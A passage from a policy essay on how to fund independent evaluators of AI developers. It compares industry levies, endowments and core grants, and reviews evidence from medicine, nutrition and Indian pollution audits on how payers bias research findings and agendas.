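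A levy can also raise less money because the research it funds succeeds. The Netherlands raised its gambling tax in January 2025 and expected an extra €108 million that year, but got €2 million, according to London Loves Business' *Britain's 40% online casino tax* (2026). One reason was that new deposit limits reduced the amount gamblers lost. If a levy-funded study led to rules like these, it would reduce the budget for the next study. California has faced this problem since 1988, when voters put a tax on cigarettes and gave 5% of the revenue to research on tobacco-related disease. That revenue has shrunk as fewer people smoke.

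New Zealand avoids much of this by setting the budget first. The government estimates the cost of its problem gambling strategy, then divides it among four sectors: casinos, gaming machines in pubs and clubs, the racing board and the lotteries commission. Each sector's share depends partly on how many people seek help because of its products. For 2022–25 the total was about NZ$76 million. If gambling shrank by a tenth, the government could still raise the same sum by charging a higher rate. The firms would complain, and the budget would depend more on the officials who estimate the need.

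### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy has funded research through a levy on drug companies since 2005. Under a 2003 law, the companies declare each year what they spent promoting medicines to doctors and other health workers. They subtract the cost of their sales staff and pay 5% of the rest to the Italian Medicines Agency, the national regulator. A company that spent €20 million on conferences, samples and advertisements would pay €1 million.

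Half of the Italian fund pays for drugs for rare diseases and for promising treatments not yet on the market. The other half covers safety monitoring, independent information about medicines, and research. The law names trials that compare one drug with another, which companies rarely want to run because a trial against a rival's cheaper product could hurt a drug that already sells well. Parliament protected these trials from both the companies and the agency's later managers by writing them into law.

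Researchers at public and nonprofit institutions could apply, but companies could not. They first sent a short outline, and those who passed sent a full protocol to a panel of outside experts. The trials they ran show what this kind of money can buy:

- The TAILOR trial, published in 2013, compared erlotinib, a newer drug that Roche sold as Tarceva, with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. Its 222 patients had lung cancer without the mutation that makes tumours most sensitive to erlotinib. Median survival was 8.2 months on the older drug and 5.4 months on the newer one.
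- ShortHER, published in 2018, tested whether about 1,250 women with breast cancer could take trastuzumab (Herceptin) for nine weeks instead of a year. After five years, 85% of the short-treatment group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 88% of the others. The trial could not establish that the short course was as good, though it caused far fewer heart problems.
- TOSCA.IT, published in 2017 and partly funded by the Italian Diabetes Society, compared two kinds of add-on pill in 3,028 people with type 2 diabetes. Rates of heart attack, stroke and death were similar.

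Roche had little reason to pay for the first two, because either could have cut its sales. ShortHER is perhaps the best evidence that the fund is fair, since its researchers reported failing to show that patients could safely take less of an expensive drug.

The weakness was that calls for proposals became irregular. The agency issued them every year from 2005 to 2009, then not until 2012, and then not until 2016. Companies still had to pay by law, but researchers went years with nothing to apply for. A hospital cannot keep a trial team together for four years on the chance of a new call, so nurses and statisticians move to other work, which in medicine often means company trials. The effect on results appears later. The ShortHER trial began recruiting in 2007 and reported more than ten years later, so a call that an agency skips today means a missing result in the 2030s.

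Compulsory payment secures a fund's income but not its spending. Britain's spending is more secure as long as UKRI keeps to its five-year budget, though a legal duty to hold a call for proposals every year would make it safer still. The Italian charge is also easier to avoid than the British one. It relies on companies' own declarations, leaves out the salaries of sales staff, and falls if a company moves its marketing money into other activities.

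### Proposals for AI

No government yet charges AI developers a levy for research, and the nearest thing to a detailed proposal is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the outside organisations that test the developers' models. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, about what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

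They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the plan, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. That looks less attractive now that the Forum manages the fund itself. The larger problem is that a company could leave the plan. A law requiring the payments would turn the plan into a levy with few other changes, and the law could use their formula as written.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy paper published in June 2026, favours pooled or government funding for outside evaluators. Either could include a levy, but companies can also pool money voluntarily, and a government can pay evaluators from general taxation, in which case the public would be paying to check the companies' products. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a federal clearinghouse is closer to a levy because it would use industry fees.

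A levy of 0.1% on sales, or $1 for every $1,000, would raise $100 million if the industry's sales were $100 billion a year.

| Rate | Raised on $100 billion of revenue | One-fifth, the British research share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 0.5%, the British rate for betting shops | $500 million | $100 million |
| 1.1%, the British rate for online gambling | $1.1 billion | $220 million |

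A levy raising $100 million a year would cover the salaries of five or six organisations the size of METR, even if every employee earned the top salary METR has advertised. It would also be more than six times the Health Effects Institute's annual spending. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would pay $40 million. If that company were instead the largest donor to a voluntary pool of the same size, and gave the same amount, the pool would lose 40% of its income if the company stopped giving.

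AI revenue may rise or fall much faster than gambling losses, so the fund would need a reserve. Suppose it spent $80 million a year and saved $20 million. After three years it would have $60 million in reserve. If revenue then halved, the levy would bring in only $50 million a year, but the reserve would let the fund keep spending $80 million a year for two more years. Rapid growth would cause a different problem, because doubling the fund in a year would not double the number of competent evaluators. METR has said that it is short of people rather than money.

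It would be harder to decide what to charge under an AI levy than under a gambling levy. Gambling firms hold licences and report their yield to a regulator, while much AI revenue is mixed up with other business. When a search engine uses a language model to answer a question and shows an advert beside it, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising money comes from AI. Koivula and Tlaie's measure, capital spending, is also flawed, because a developer that rents its computing power spends little capital, while the cloud company that owns the data centres spends a great deal. A simpler rule would apply the levy to all the revenue of specialist AI companies and an agreed share of the revenue of diversified ones, though some cases would still be disputed.

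A national levy would normally apply to sales in that country. A country with 4% of the $100 billion would raise $4 million a year at 0.1%, enough for a small research programme but not for a serious testing organisation. Smaller countries would need to pool their levies or charge a higher rate. The United States, and probably the European Union, could raise much more alone.

A levy with an expiry date would let companies do some of the bargaining that compulsory payment is meant to prevent. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, mainly to speed up its reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. No company can withdraw on its own, but together they can regularly ask for something in return. An AI levy would be especially vulnerable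 to this because only a handful of large developers would pay it. Lawmakers could set the rate without an end date and let an independent body adjust it within fixed limits.

Even a permanent levy could pay for many evaluators without getting any of them access to unreleased models, unless the same law required developers to provide it.

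## The case for core funding and endowments

Researchers funded by a levy still have to reapply when their grants end. Some of UKRI's gambling grants run for three years, and a scholar who wants a fourth year of funding has to go back to the same funder. Supporters of core funding and endowments think the need to reapply matters more than who pays, because a funder has power over researchers only while it can withdraw their money.

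### Money the payer can't take back

A foundation with no stake in AI might give an institute that studies AI developers $5 million a year and decide each December whether to continue. A developer might give a second such institute $125 million outright, with no conditions, board seat or further contact, and that institute would live on the investment returns. Every autumn, the first institute's director would have to wonder what the foundation's staff will think of the year's work. The second institute's director could publish a report that loses the developer a government contract without affecting the next year's budget. By this argument, the endowed institute is freer, even though its money came from a company it studies.

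The other funding designs are careful about where the money comes from, but researchers could still lose it. HEI's sponsors can drop out, METR's donors can lose interest, and ministers can shrink UKRI's research share.

Secure money also lets researchers work on questions nobody has asked them to answer. RAND, an American research institute that works mostly for government clients, uses donations to study problems those clients might find too large, complicated or novel to take on, according to its *How We're Funded*. An institute with core funding can start on such a question the week it comes up.

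The argument for endowments is strong on autonomy and financial independence but weak on credibility, because few readers would trust an institute endowed by OpenAI, even if the gift were irrevocable. It also doesn't account for the donor's choice of recipient. A donor that can never withdraw its money has a strong reason to pick people it already agrees with.

### Four forms of secure money

An annual core grant lets an organisation choose its own topics, but the funder regains influence each year when it decides whether to renew. A director who has to give staff three or four months' notice needs that decision well before the year ends, so the money is secure for only about eight months.

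A multi-year core grant commits the funder to several years of general support, usually paid in instalments. The funder's influence is weakest just after signing and grows as the grant nears its end, because the people who will decide on renewal are reading the current work. If the agreement lets the funder stop the instalments, it is in effect an annual grant.

A funder that gives a lump sum loses control of the money once it pays. After that, the recipient can be swayed only by the hope of a second gift, which is faint at first but strong once the money runs low.

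A permanent endowment never needs renewal, but its founder can still shape it through the deed of gift, which sets the mission, and through the first trustees, who usually choose their successors. Some founders also reserve board seats for themselves or their families. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to train Princeton students for government service, through a foundation on whose board the family held three of the seven seats. In 2002 their children sued, saying that Princeton had spent the money on other things. The university settled in 2008, decades after both donors had died, paying $50 million to a new foundation and $40 million towards the family's legal costs.

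That case is a reason to give an institute a broad mission. A mission "to study the effects of AI on the public" leaves a donor's heirs little to sue over, while one "to study the risks of AI-designed weapons" could tie the institute to a question that others have already answered.

### What an endowment costs

At a 4% payout rate, an institute that spends $20 million a year needs an endowment of $500 million. If the $71 million that donors have committed to METR were made an endowment, it would yield about $2.8 million a year, enough to pay five or six people METR's top advertised salary. Spending the $71 million over five years would provide about $14 million a year.

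The payout rate is low because the fund has to grow with prices. The usual calculation subtracts expected inflation from expected returns. Drew Faust, then president of Harvard, wrote in *A letter from President Faust* (2015) that the university expected its investments to return 8% a year and inflation to run at 3%, so it could spend about 5%. With the same inflation forecast, an institute that expected 7% returns could spend 4%. If inflation instead ran at 5% for ten years and the institute kept spending 4%, its fund would buy about 17% less than at the start.

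Actual returns leave little room to spend more than 4% a year. The endowment of the Kresge Foundation, a large American charity, returned 7.1% a year over the decade to December 2025, according to its *2025 Financials*. Returns can be much higher in a single year. American college endowments worth more than $5 billion returned 11.8% in the 2025 financial year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026). But an institute that based its budget on such a year would soon have to cut spending.

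Many endowments calculate their payout on an average of recent values to avoid sudden cuts when markets fall. If a $500 million fund loses a fifth of its value and doesn't recover, averaging makes its payout fall gradually.

| | Value of the fund | 4% of current value | 4% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $500 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| One year on | $400 million | $16 million | $18.7 million |
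| Two years on | $400 million | $16 million | $17.3 million |
| Three years on | $400 million | $16 million | $16 million |

Averaging gives the institute two years to shrink, but it means spending slightly more than 4% of a fund that has just lost value. Trustees can raise the rate further for a while. Princeton normally spends between 4% and 6.25% of its endowment. Its president expected to go above 6% in the 2020–21 pandemic year but said the university could not keep that up, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *This Is How Princeton's Endowment Works*. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, Princeton raised its spending rate and still had to make large budget cuts.

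### A century of Russell Sage money

In 1907 Margaret Olivia Sage, the widow of a railway financier, gave $10 million to set up the Russell Sage Foundation in New York for "the improvement of social and living conditions in the United States". In her letter of gift, she told the trustees to hold the principal and spend the income.

Within weeks the foundation was paying for the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of how the city's working families lived and worked. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's own *Foundation History*, the findings helped end the twelve-hour day and the seven-day week in the steel mills, though the mills kept the twelve-hour day until the 1920s. The steel companies were among the most powerful firms in the country, but they had no way to cut off the survey's funding. The survey is about as close a precedent as the history of endowments offers for the research people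 now want done on AI companies.

The fund has lasted. Ten million dollars in 1907 bought roughly what $300 million did in 2022, and in August 2022 the foundation's investments were worth $378 million, down from $438 million a year earlier. In those twelve months the Russell Sage Foundation lost $45 million on its investments and withdrew another $13 million for its programmes, according to its *Independent Auditor's Report*. Yet its spending fell only from $16.7 million to $15.4 million, and it regained about half of the lost wealth the following year. A charity that lived on annual gifts could hardly have got through a 14% fall in its assets with so small a cut in spending.

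An endowment makes the foundation secure, though, not everyone it funds. The Russell Sage Foundation helps plan each study it funds and reserves the right to publish the results. In the years after 1945, its trustees shifted their focus to strengthening social science and phased out all their existing grants to charities, even though the foundation was one of the most secure institutions in America. A job at an endowed institute therefore protects an AI researcher far more than a grant from one.

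### An endowed institute that still raises money

The department-store owner Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, in 1930 with a gift meant to let scholars push "beyond the limits of human knowledge". That mission is broad enough to cover almost any research. The institute, where Albert Einstein spent his last two decades, has a small permanent faculty, and no donor tells them what to study.

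The Institute for Advanced Study had investments of $1.25 billion in June 2025 and had spent $92.7 million that year, according to its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*. That spending was 7.4% of its investments. At a 4% payout, the institute would need an endowment of about $2.3 billion to cover it, so it also raises money. That year it recorded $60.9 million in private gifts and grants, much of it for the endowment and buildings, and $5.3 million from government. In 2016 it drew $38.9 million from its endowment, compared with $10.8 million in private gifts and $7 million in government grants.

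Endowed institutions tend to grow until the endowment no longer covers their spending, and their directors start hoping for the next gift again. Even so, a director with $50 million a year already assured can turn down a donor who wants too much. The institute has never faced pressure from an industry it studies, since its scholars mostly work on mathematics, physics and history. Its record shows how well an endowment supports curiosity, but gives little evidence of whether one would protect research from an angry company.

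### A founding grant for a Washington think tank

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives policymakers research on AI and national security. It began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy gave further general support of $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021, bringing the total for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said this support let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables", according to CSET. By late 2021 the centre had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. If the $100 million had been an endowment, it would have yielded about $4 million a year, and CSET would have been a fraction of the size.

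Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is unusually frank about the reasons for the grant, which show how much a funder can decide before it pays anything. Open Philanthropy worried that drawing attention to AI could bring premature regulation, and was reassured because it believed CSET shared its caution. A member of CSET's founding team had come from Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left.

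Matheny left for the White House in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy still gave the $38.9 million that August. Murdick told The Hoya, in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, that the first grant had been a risk and the new one was "validation funding". That is a fair description of renewal, since the staff had great freedom over their topics for two and a half years and the same funder then judged their work.

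The founding money was due to run out in 2025, and CSET is now raising funds from many sources. *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a CSET job notice from September 2026, lists contributing to proposals, reporting to funders and meeting prospective ones among the duties. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor of more than $10 million listed in CSET's *Funding Policy*. Google's charitable arm has given between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, the data company Scale AI and the AI Safety Fund have given smaller sums. The list gives no dates, so some of the company gifts may have arrived while the founding money was still plentiful. CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff, and the company gifts are small beside the founding grants. Still, a centre that began with one philanthropic backer and years of secure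 funding now takes money from several firms in the industry it writes about. A grant with an end date only delays the need to find new funders.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and funds research on them. The gift was worth about $665 million on paper at the time, though selling that much would have pushed down the price. FLI states on its *Finances* page that the gift was unconditional and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

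FLI uses this freedom to refuse donations from AI companies and governments, and in 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It did little fundraising that year and covered the gap from what it calls "funds functioning as an endowment".

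That phrase is an accounting term for money that a board has chosen to treat as an endowment and may spend whenever it likes, unlike Mrs Sage's $10 million. At a 4% payout, FLI would need about $1.15 billion to spend $46.2 million a year forever. Unless its investments have done extraordinarily well, it is probably spending down its capital, so the gift is more like a large lump sum than a permanent endowment.

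Buterin's influence seems to have ended when he sent the money, apart from the chance of another gift. The founders' influence has lasted longer. Jaan Tallinn, the investor who also backed the AI Safety Fund, has been on FLI's board from the start and has donated in the past. He has one of five votes and is under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the policy matters in his case.

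FLI's finances page does not list what the remaining money is invested in. An organisation that takes no funding from AI companies could still earn money from owning their shares, and a supporter has no way to find out.

### Who checks an institute that nobody can defund?

Some people probably stop trying when they can't lose their funding. Economists have measured how security affects scientists' choices, so we don't have to guess. The more serious problem is that no outsider has the standing to object when trustees make a mistake.

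The Russell Sage Foundation ran into this early. Robert de Forest, Mrs Sage's lawyer and a trustee, wanted to invest up to half the capital in housing that would earn a return while helping the poor. Mrs Sage was uneasy and allowed a quarter. The foundation then built Forest Hills Gardens, a model suburb in Queens, through a company that de Forest ran, using the architect who had designed his house. Homes there soon became too expensive for the working families they were meant for. By 1922 the foundation had lost $300,000 on the project, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and an outside funder would have questioned it long before then.

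Defenders reply that endowments exist to remove accountability to a payer, and that something safer can replace it, usually periodic review. In 1970 the foundation's president, Orville Brim, opened its files to a group of radical sociologists, who criticised it for neglecting powerless groups and for preferring applied research to direct action. The review caused him some embarrassment but did not reduce the foundation's money, which is how such a review should work.

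Brim chose to do this, but a complacent president wouldn't have. A deed of gift could require a published outside review every five years, by people chosen by neither the donor nor the trustees, and require the trustees to respond publicly. If an institute fails badly twice in a row, the deed could transfer the capital to another research body with a similar mission. The money should never go back to the donor, who could otherwise use the review to withdraw it.

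### Capital in a fast-moving field

Locking up $500 million to spend $20 million a year is hard to defend if the next five years matter most, because the same money would fund five institutes of that size for five years. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, Roebuck, disliked perpetual endowments for a similar reason. He thought each generation should deal with its own problems, and he ordered his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died.

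A fund with a fixed lifetime falls between a lump sum and an endowment. The table shows the yearly budget that $100 million could support, in constant prices, if it earned 4% a year above inflation.

| Lifetime of the fund | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $22.5 million |
| 10 years | $12.3 million |
| 20 years | $7.4 million |
| For ever | $4 million |

For AI, spending a fund down over ten years looks about right. That is long enough to hire people away from secure jobs and to outlast several generations of models, and it triples the annual budget compared with a permanent fund. The weakness is that staff will start looking for work near the end, and AI developers are the obvious employers. An institute could reduce this problem by setting aside a year's pay for everyone.

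Permanent endowments still make sense for work with no natural end, such as keeping long-term records of incidents or training researchers. This work is also cheap enough for a modest endowment to cover.

### Owning shares in the studied firms

An endowment invested in an ordinary portfolio now depends partly on AI companies. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An institute with $500 million in a fund that tracked the index would have had more than $150 million in them. A single report is unlikely to move those shares enough to tempt a researcher to skew it, but the trustees would see their budget rise and fall with the industry, and critics could easily question the institute's independence.

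Shares in AI companies suit an evaluator of those companies badly, because an evaluator's main asset is its credibility. The reasonable argument for keeping them is that an AI institute would have more money as AI spread, just when people needed more research on it. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, makes the general point that a charity which invests in firms it opposes has the most money when those firms are doing the most harm. That may be a good reason for a foundation that only gives money away to keep such shares.

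An exclusion rule bars the endowment from investing in certain companies, as the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, bars investment in tobacco. For AI, it is hard to decide which companies the rule should cover. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so a rule that named only the specialist developers would miss most of the exposure. A rule that also covered their big shareholders and chip suppliers would exclude about a third of the American stock market, and the endowment would lag the market whenever those companies boomed.

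Trustees also have to be able to check that investments follow the exclusion rule. The Russell Sage Foundation holds private equity partnerships, and the Institute for Advanced Study invests in hedge funds and limited partnerships, where outside managers choose the assets. An institute with an exclusion rule would have to make such managers disclose their holdings, or not use those managers. Gifts of shares in a developer that hasn't gone public need a separate clause, since the institute may be unable to sell them for years. An independent trustee could hold the shares until the institute can sell them.

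Government bonds would avoid the conflict, but they pay less. If safe bonds earned 2% above inflation, a permanent budget of $20 million a year would require $1 billion instead of $500 million. An institute that plans to spend its money within five years can avoid the conflict much more easily, because putting that money in shares would be unwise anyway.

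## Do payers change the findings, or the questions that get asked?

A strong contract makes it fairly safe for researchers to take money from a firm they study if the main danger is distorted findings, but not if firms do more damage by deciding which questions get asked. Medicine has the most evidence on which danger is greater, because most published drug trials name their funder and a reader can usually judge whether the result is good or bad for the product.

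### Company money and drug trials

Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. They collected 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others, and pooled the comparisons. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

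The pooled figures are risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. The ratio for favourable results was 1.27, so if 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 company-funded studies would.

| What the papers compared | Ratio, company-funded to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
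| Results favour the product on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. Company-funded papers also more often drew conclusions that didn't match their own results (fourth row), which matters because many busy doctors read little beyond the conclusions.

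Company-funded studies did as well as the others at assigning patients at random, hiding the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, following patients to the end, and reporting all the outcomes they had measured. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that these standard quality checks cannot explain. A standard for AI evaluations that checked only methods could miss a similar bias.

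A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak rival, or against too low a dose of a strong one. The Cochrane reviewers wrote that sponsors can influence how researchers frame a study's question, as well as its design, conduct and analysis, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*.

Stephan Heres and colleagues found what looks like an example in 2006, in trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had paid for 33 of the trials, and in 90% of those the summary favoured the sponsor's drug. They titled their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. An innocent explanation for the Cochrane result is that companies only pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. That may account for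 some of the gap, but it can't fully explain the antipsychotic results, because three rival drugs can't each be the best.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom tested the innocent explanation more directly by looking at psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. She found that a drug looked about 36% more effective when its maker had paid for the trial. Differences in trial design and in the patients explained little of this. Unpublished trials seem to explain more, although Drug Discovery News reported that the study could not count all of them. Oostrom recommended requiring researchers to publish every result. The Health Effects Institute already publishes all of its results, and a funding contract can promise the same.

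Heres pointed to the way companies set up comparisons, and Oostrom to the results they don't publish. Both could be right, since a company that wants a favorable result can use either method. Only withholding results changes the findings in the ordinary sense. A company that tests its drug against a low dose of a competitor's has chosen a favorable question, and the answer may be true.

A second funder may slightly reduce a company's influence on the findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials that companies funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that they co-funded (80%). But these were all highly cited trials, and doctors probably cite successes more than failures, which would raise both percentages. Companies may also co-fund different kinds of trial from those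 they fund alone.

Food research shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the whole study. Of the 35 studies that gave people a drink or otherwise intervened, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

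### An experiment on who hires the checker

These studies compare research that different payers chose to fund, so they can't show what the same researcher would have reported to a different payer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to showing that.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks and pays the auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the air and water. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had presumably never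 taken all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these arrangements. They took all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for the audits, and at random put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
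2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they found.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

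The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of those factories, without warning the auditors that they might do so.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found 59% of factories over the limit. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of re-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory complying.

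Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to file such a false report. Some fudging continued, since 39% of their particle readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them, so the change didn't come from more honest firms signing up for the scheme.

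About six months after the last audits, average emissions at the factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

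The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far over the pollution limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

### Which change did the work

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately.

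Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before accuracy affected their pay, so random assignment, central payment and re-checks must together have had some effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. That suggests the bonuses mattered too, but this comparison is weaker than the main one because it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

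Re-checks may also have worked partly because auditors feared being caught. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate even at factories under the old rules, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Higher pay alone explains little, because audit firms that earned the extra income kept under-reporting for the clients who hired them directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditor, lenient firms would still win the work, even with the fee coming from a central pool. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could take the fee from the pool and a bribe from the factory. The experiment did not test central payment alone, so it does not show that an AI assessment fund that copied only that part would keep assessors honest.

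A fund for AI evaluations could adopt the re-checks by paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Mismatches would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because pollution has a legal limit and an agreed way to measure it, while two competent teams that test a model for scheming may honestly disagree. The cheating in Gujarat was also cruder than anything critics have alleged against AI evaluators. But the audit system there already had certification, forced rotation and the threat of being struck off, much the same safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors, and false reporting was still widespread while the factories hired the auditors.

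### What never gets studied

Gujarat's auditors could not choose what to investigate, because the rules specified which pollutants to measure. Most researchers and their funders have more choice.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, is a scoping review that maps 36 studies without pooling their numbers. Nineteen compared the topics that different funders paid for and found that industry money tended to go to products, processes and activities that companies could sell. Another seven used companies' internal documents to show how firms had promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions, as the cigarette companies did through the Council for Tobacco Research. The remaining ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

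The review gives no overall figure for the size of the effect because the studies varied too much to produce one. The comparisons of topics can't show whether the money changed what researchers did or went to people who were already doing it. The document studies are much better at showing intent, but researchers mostly get to read such documents after a lawsuit or a leak, so they know most about the industries that behaved worst.

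Firms can sometimes influence the agenda without paying for the research. Cristin Kearns, Stanton Glantz and Laura Schmidt (2015) used sugar industry documents to study how the US National Institute of Dental Research planned its programme against tooth decay around 1970. The industry sent the institute a report on research priorities, and 78% of it went into the institute's first call for research contracts. The call left out work that could have hurt the industry.

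Another way to study a payer's effect is to see what researchers do when the payer leaves. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina and colleagues, linked grant records from 22 American universities to publications, patents and census data on careers, then looked for narrow fields in which federal funding had suddenly dropped by a large amount. Such cuts are useful to study because the affected researchers did nothing to cause them. After a cut, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-technology companies, but they patented more. The lost publications tended to be the better ones, and the extra patents tended to be less important.

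Babina and colleagues attribute part of this to a shift from federal to private money. A company that pays for university research often wants to own the results, whereas a federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish them. This only indirectly supports the worry that payers influence which questions get asked. The study counts the kinds of output researchers produced, so it doesn't show whether they dropped a question because a company disliked it. Some probably published less because they had less money.

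### Selection without corruption

A firm can also change what a field finds without changing anybody's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how, using a computer model of a scientific community. Simulated scientists test two treatments, share their results and update their beliefs. They are honest but use different methods, some of which happen to favour the worse treatment. The company that sells that treatment gives more money to the scientists whose methods favour it. Those scientists run more experiments, so their results fill more of the literature. Because the community rewards productive people, newcomers tend to adopt their methods too.

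Suppose two equally funded groups each run ten studies a year on whether a product causes harm. One uses a sensitive method and finds harm in 80% of its studies, while the other uses a less sensitive method and finds harm in 40%. The manufacturer then increases the second group's budget eightfold and never speaks to anyone about their results.

| Second group's budget | Studies by the first group | Studies by the second group | Studies that find harm | Share of all studies |
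|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first group's | 10 | 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Doubled once | 10 | 20 | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Doubled twice | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| Doubled three times | 10 | 80 | 40 of 90 | 44% |

Most studies used to find harm, and now most don't, even though nobody has changed a method or hidden a result. Neither a careful contract nor a rule that the second group must publish everything would have made a difference. A reviewer who simply counted the studies would get the wrong impression, and so would one who weighted them by size if the second group's studies were also bigger.

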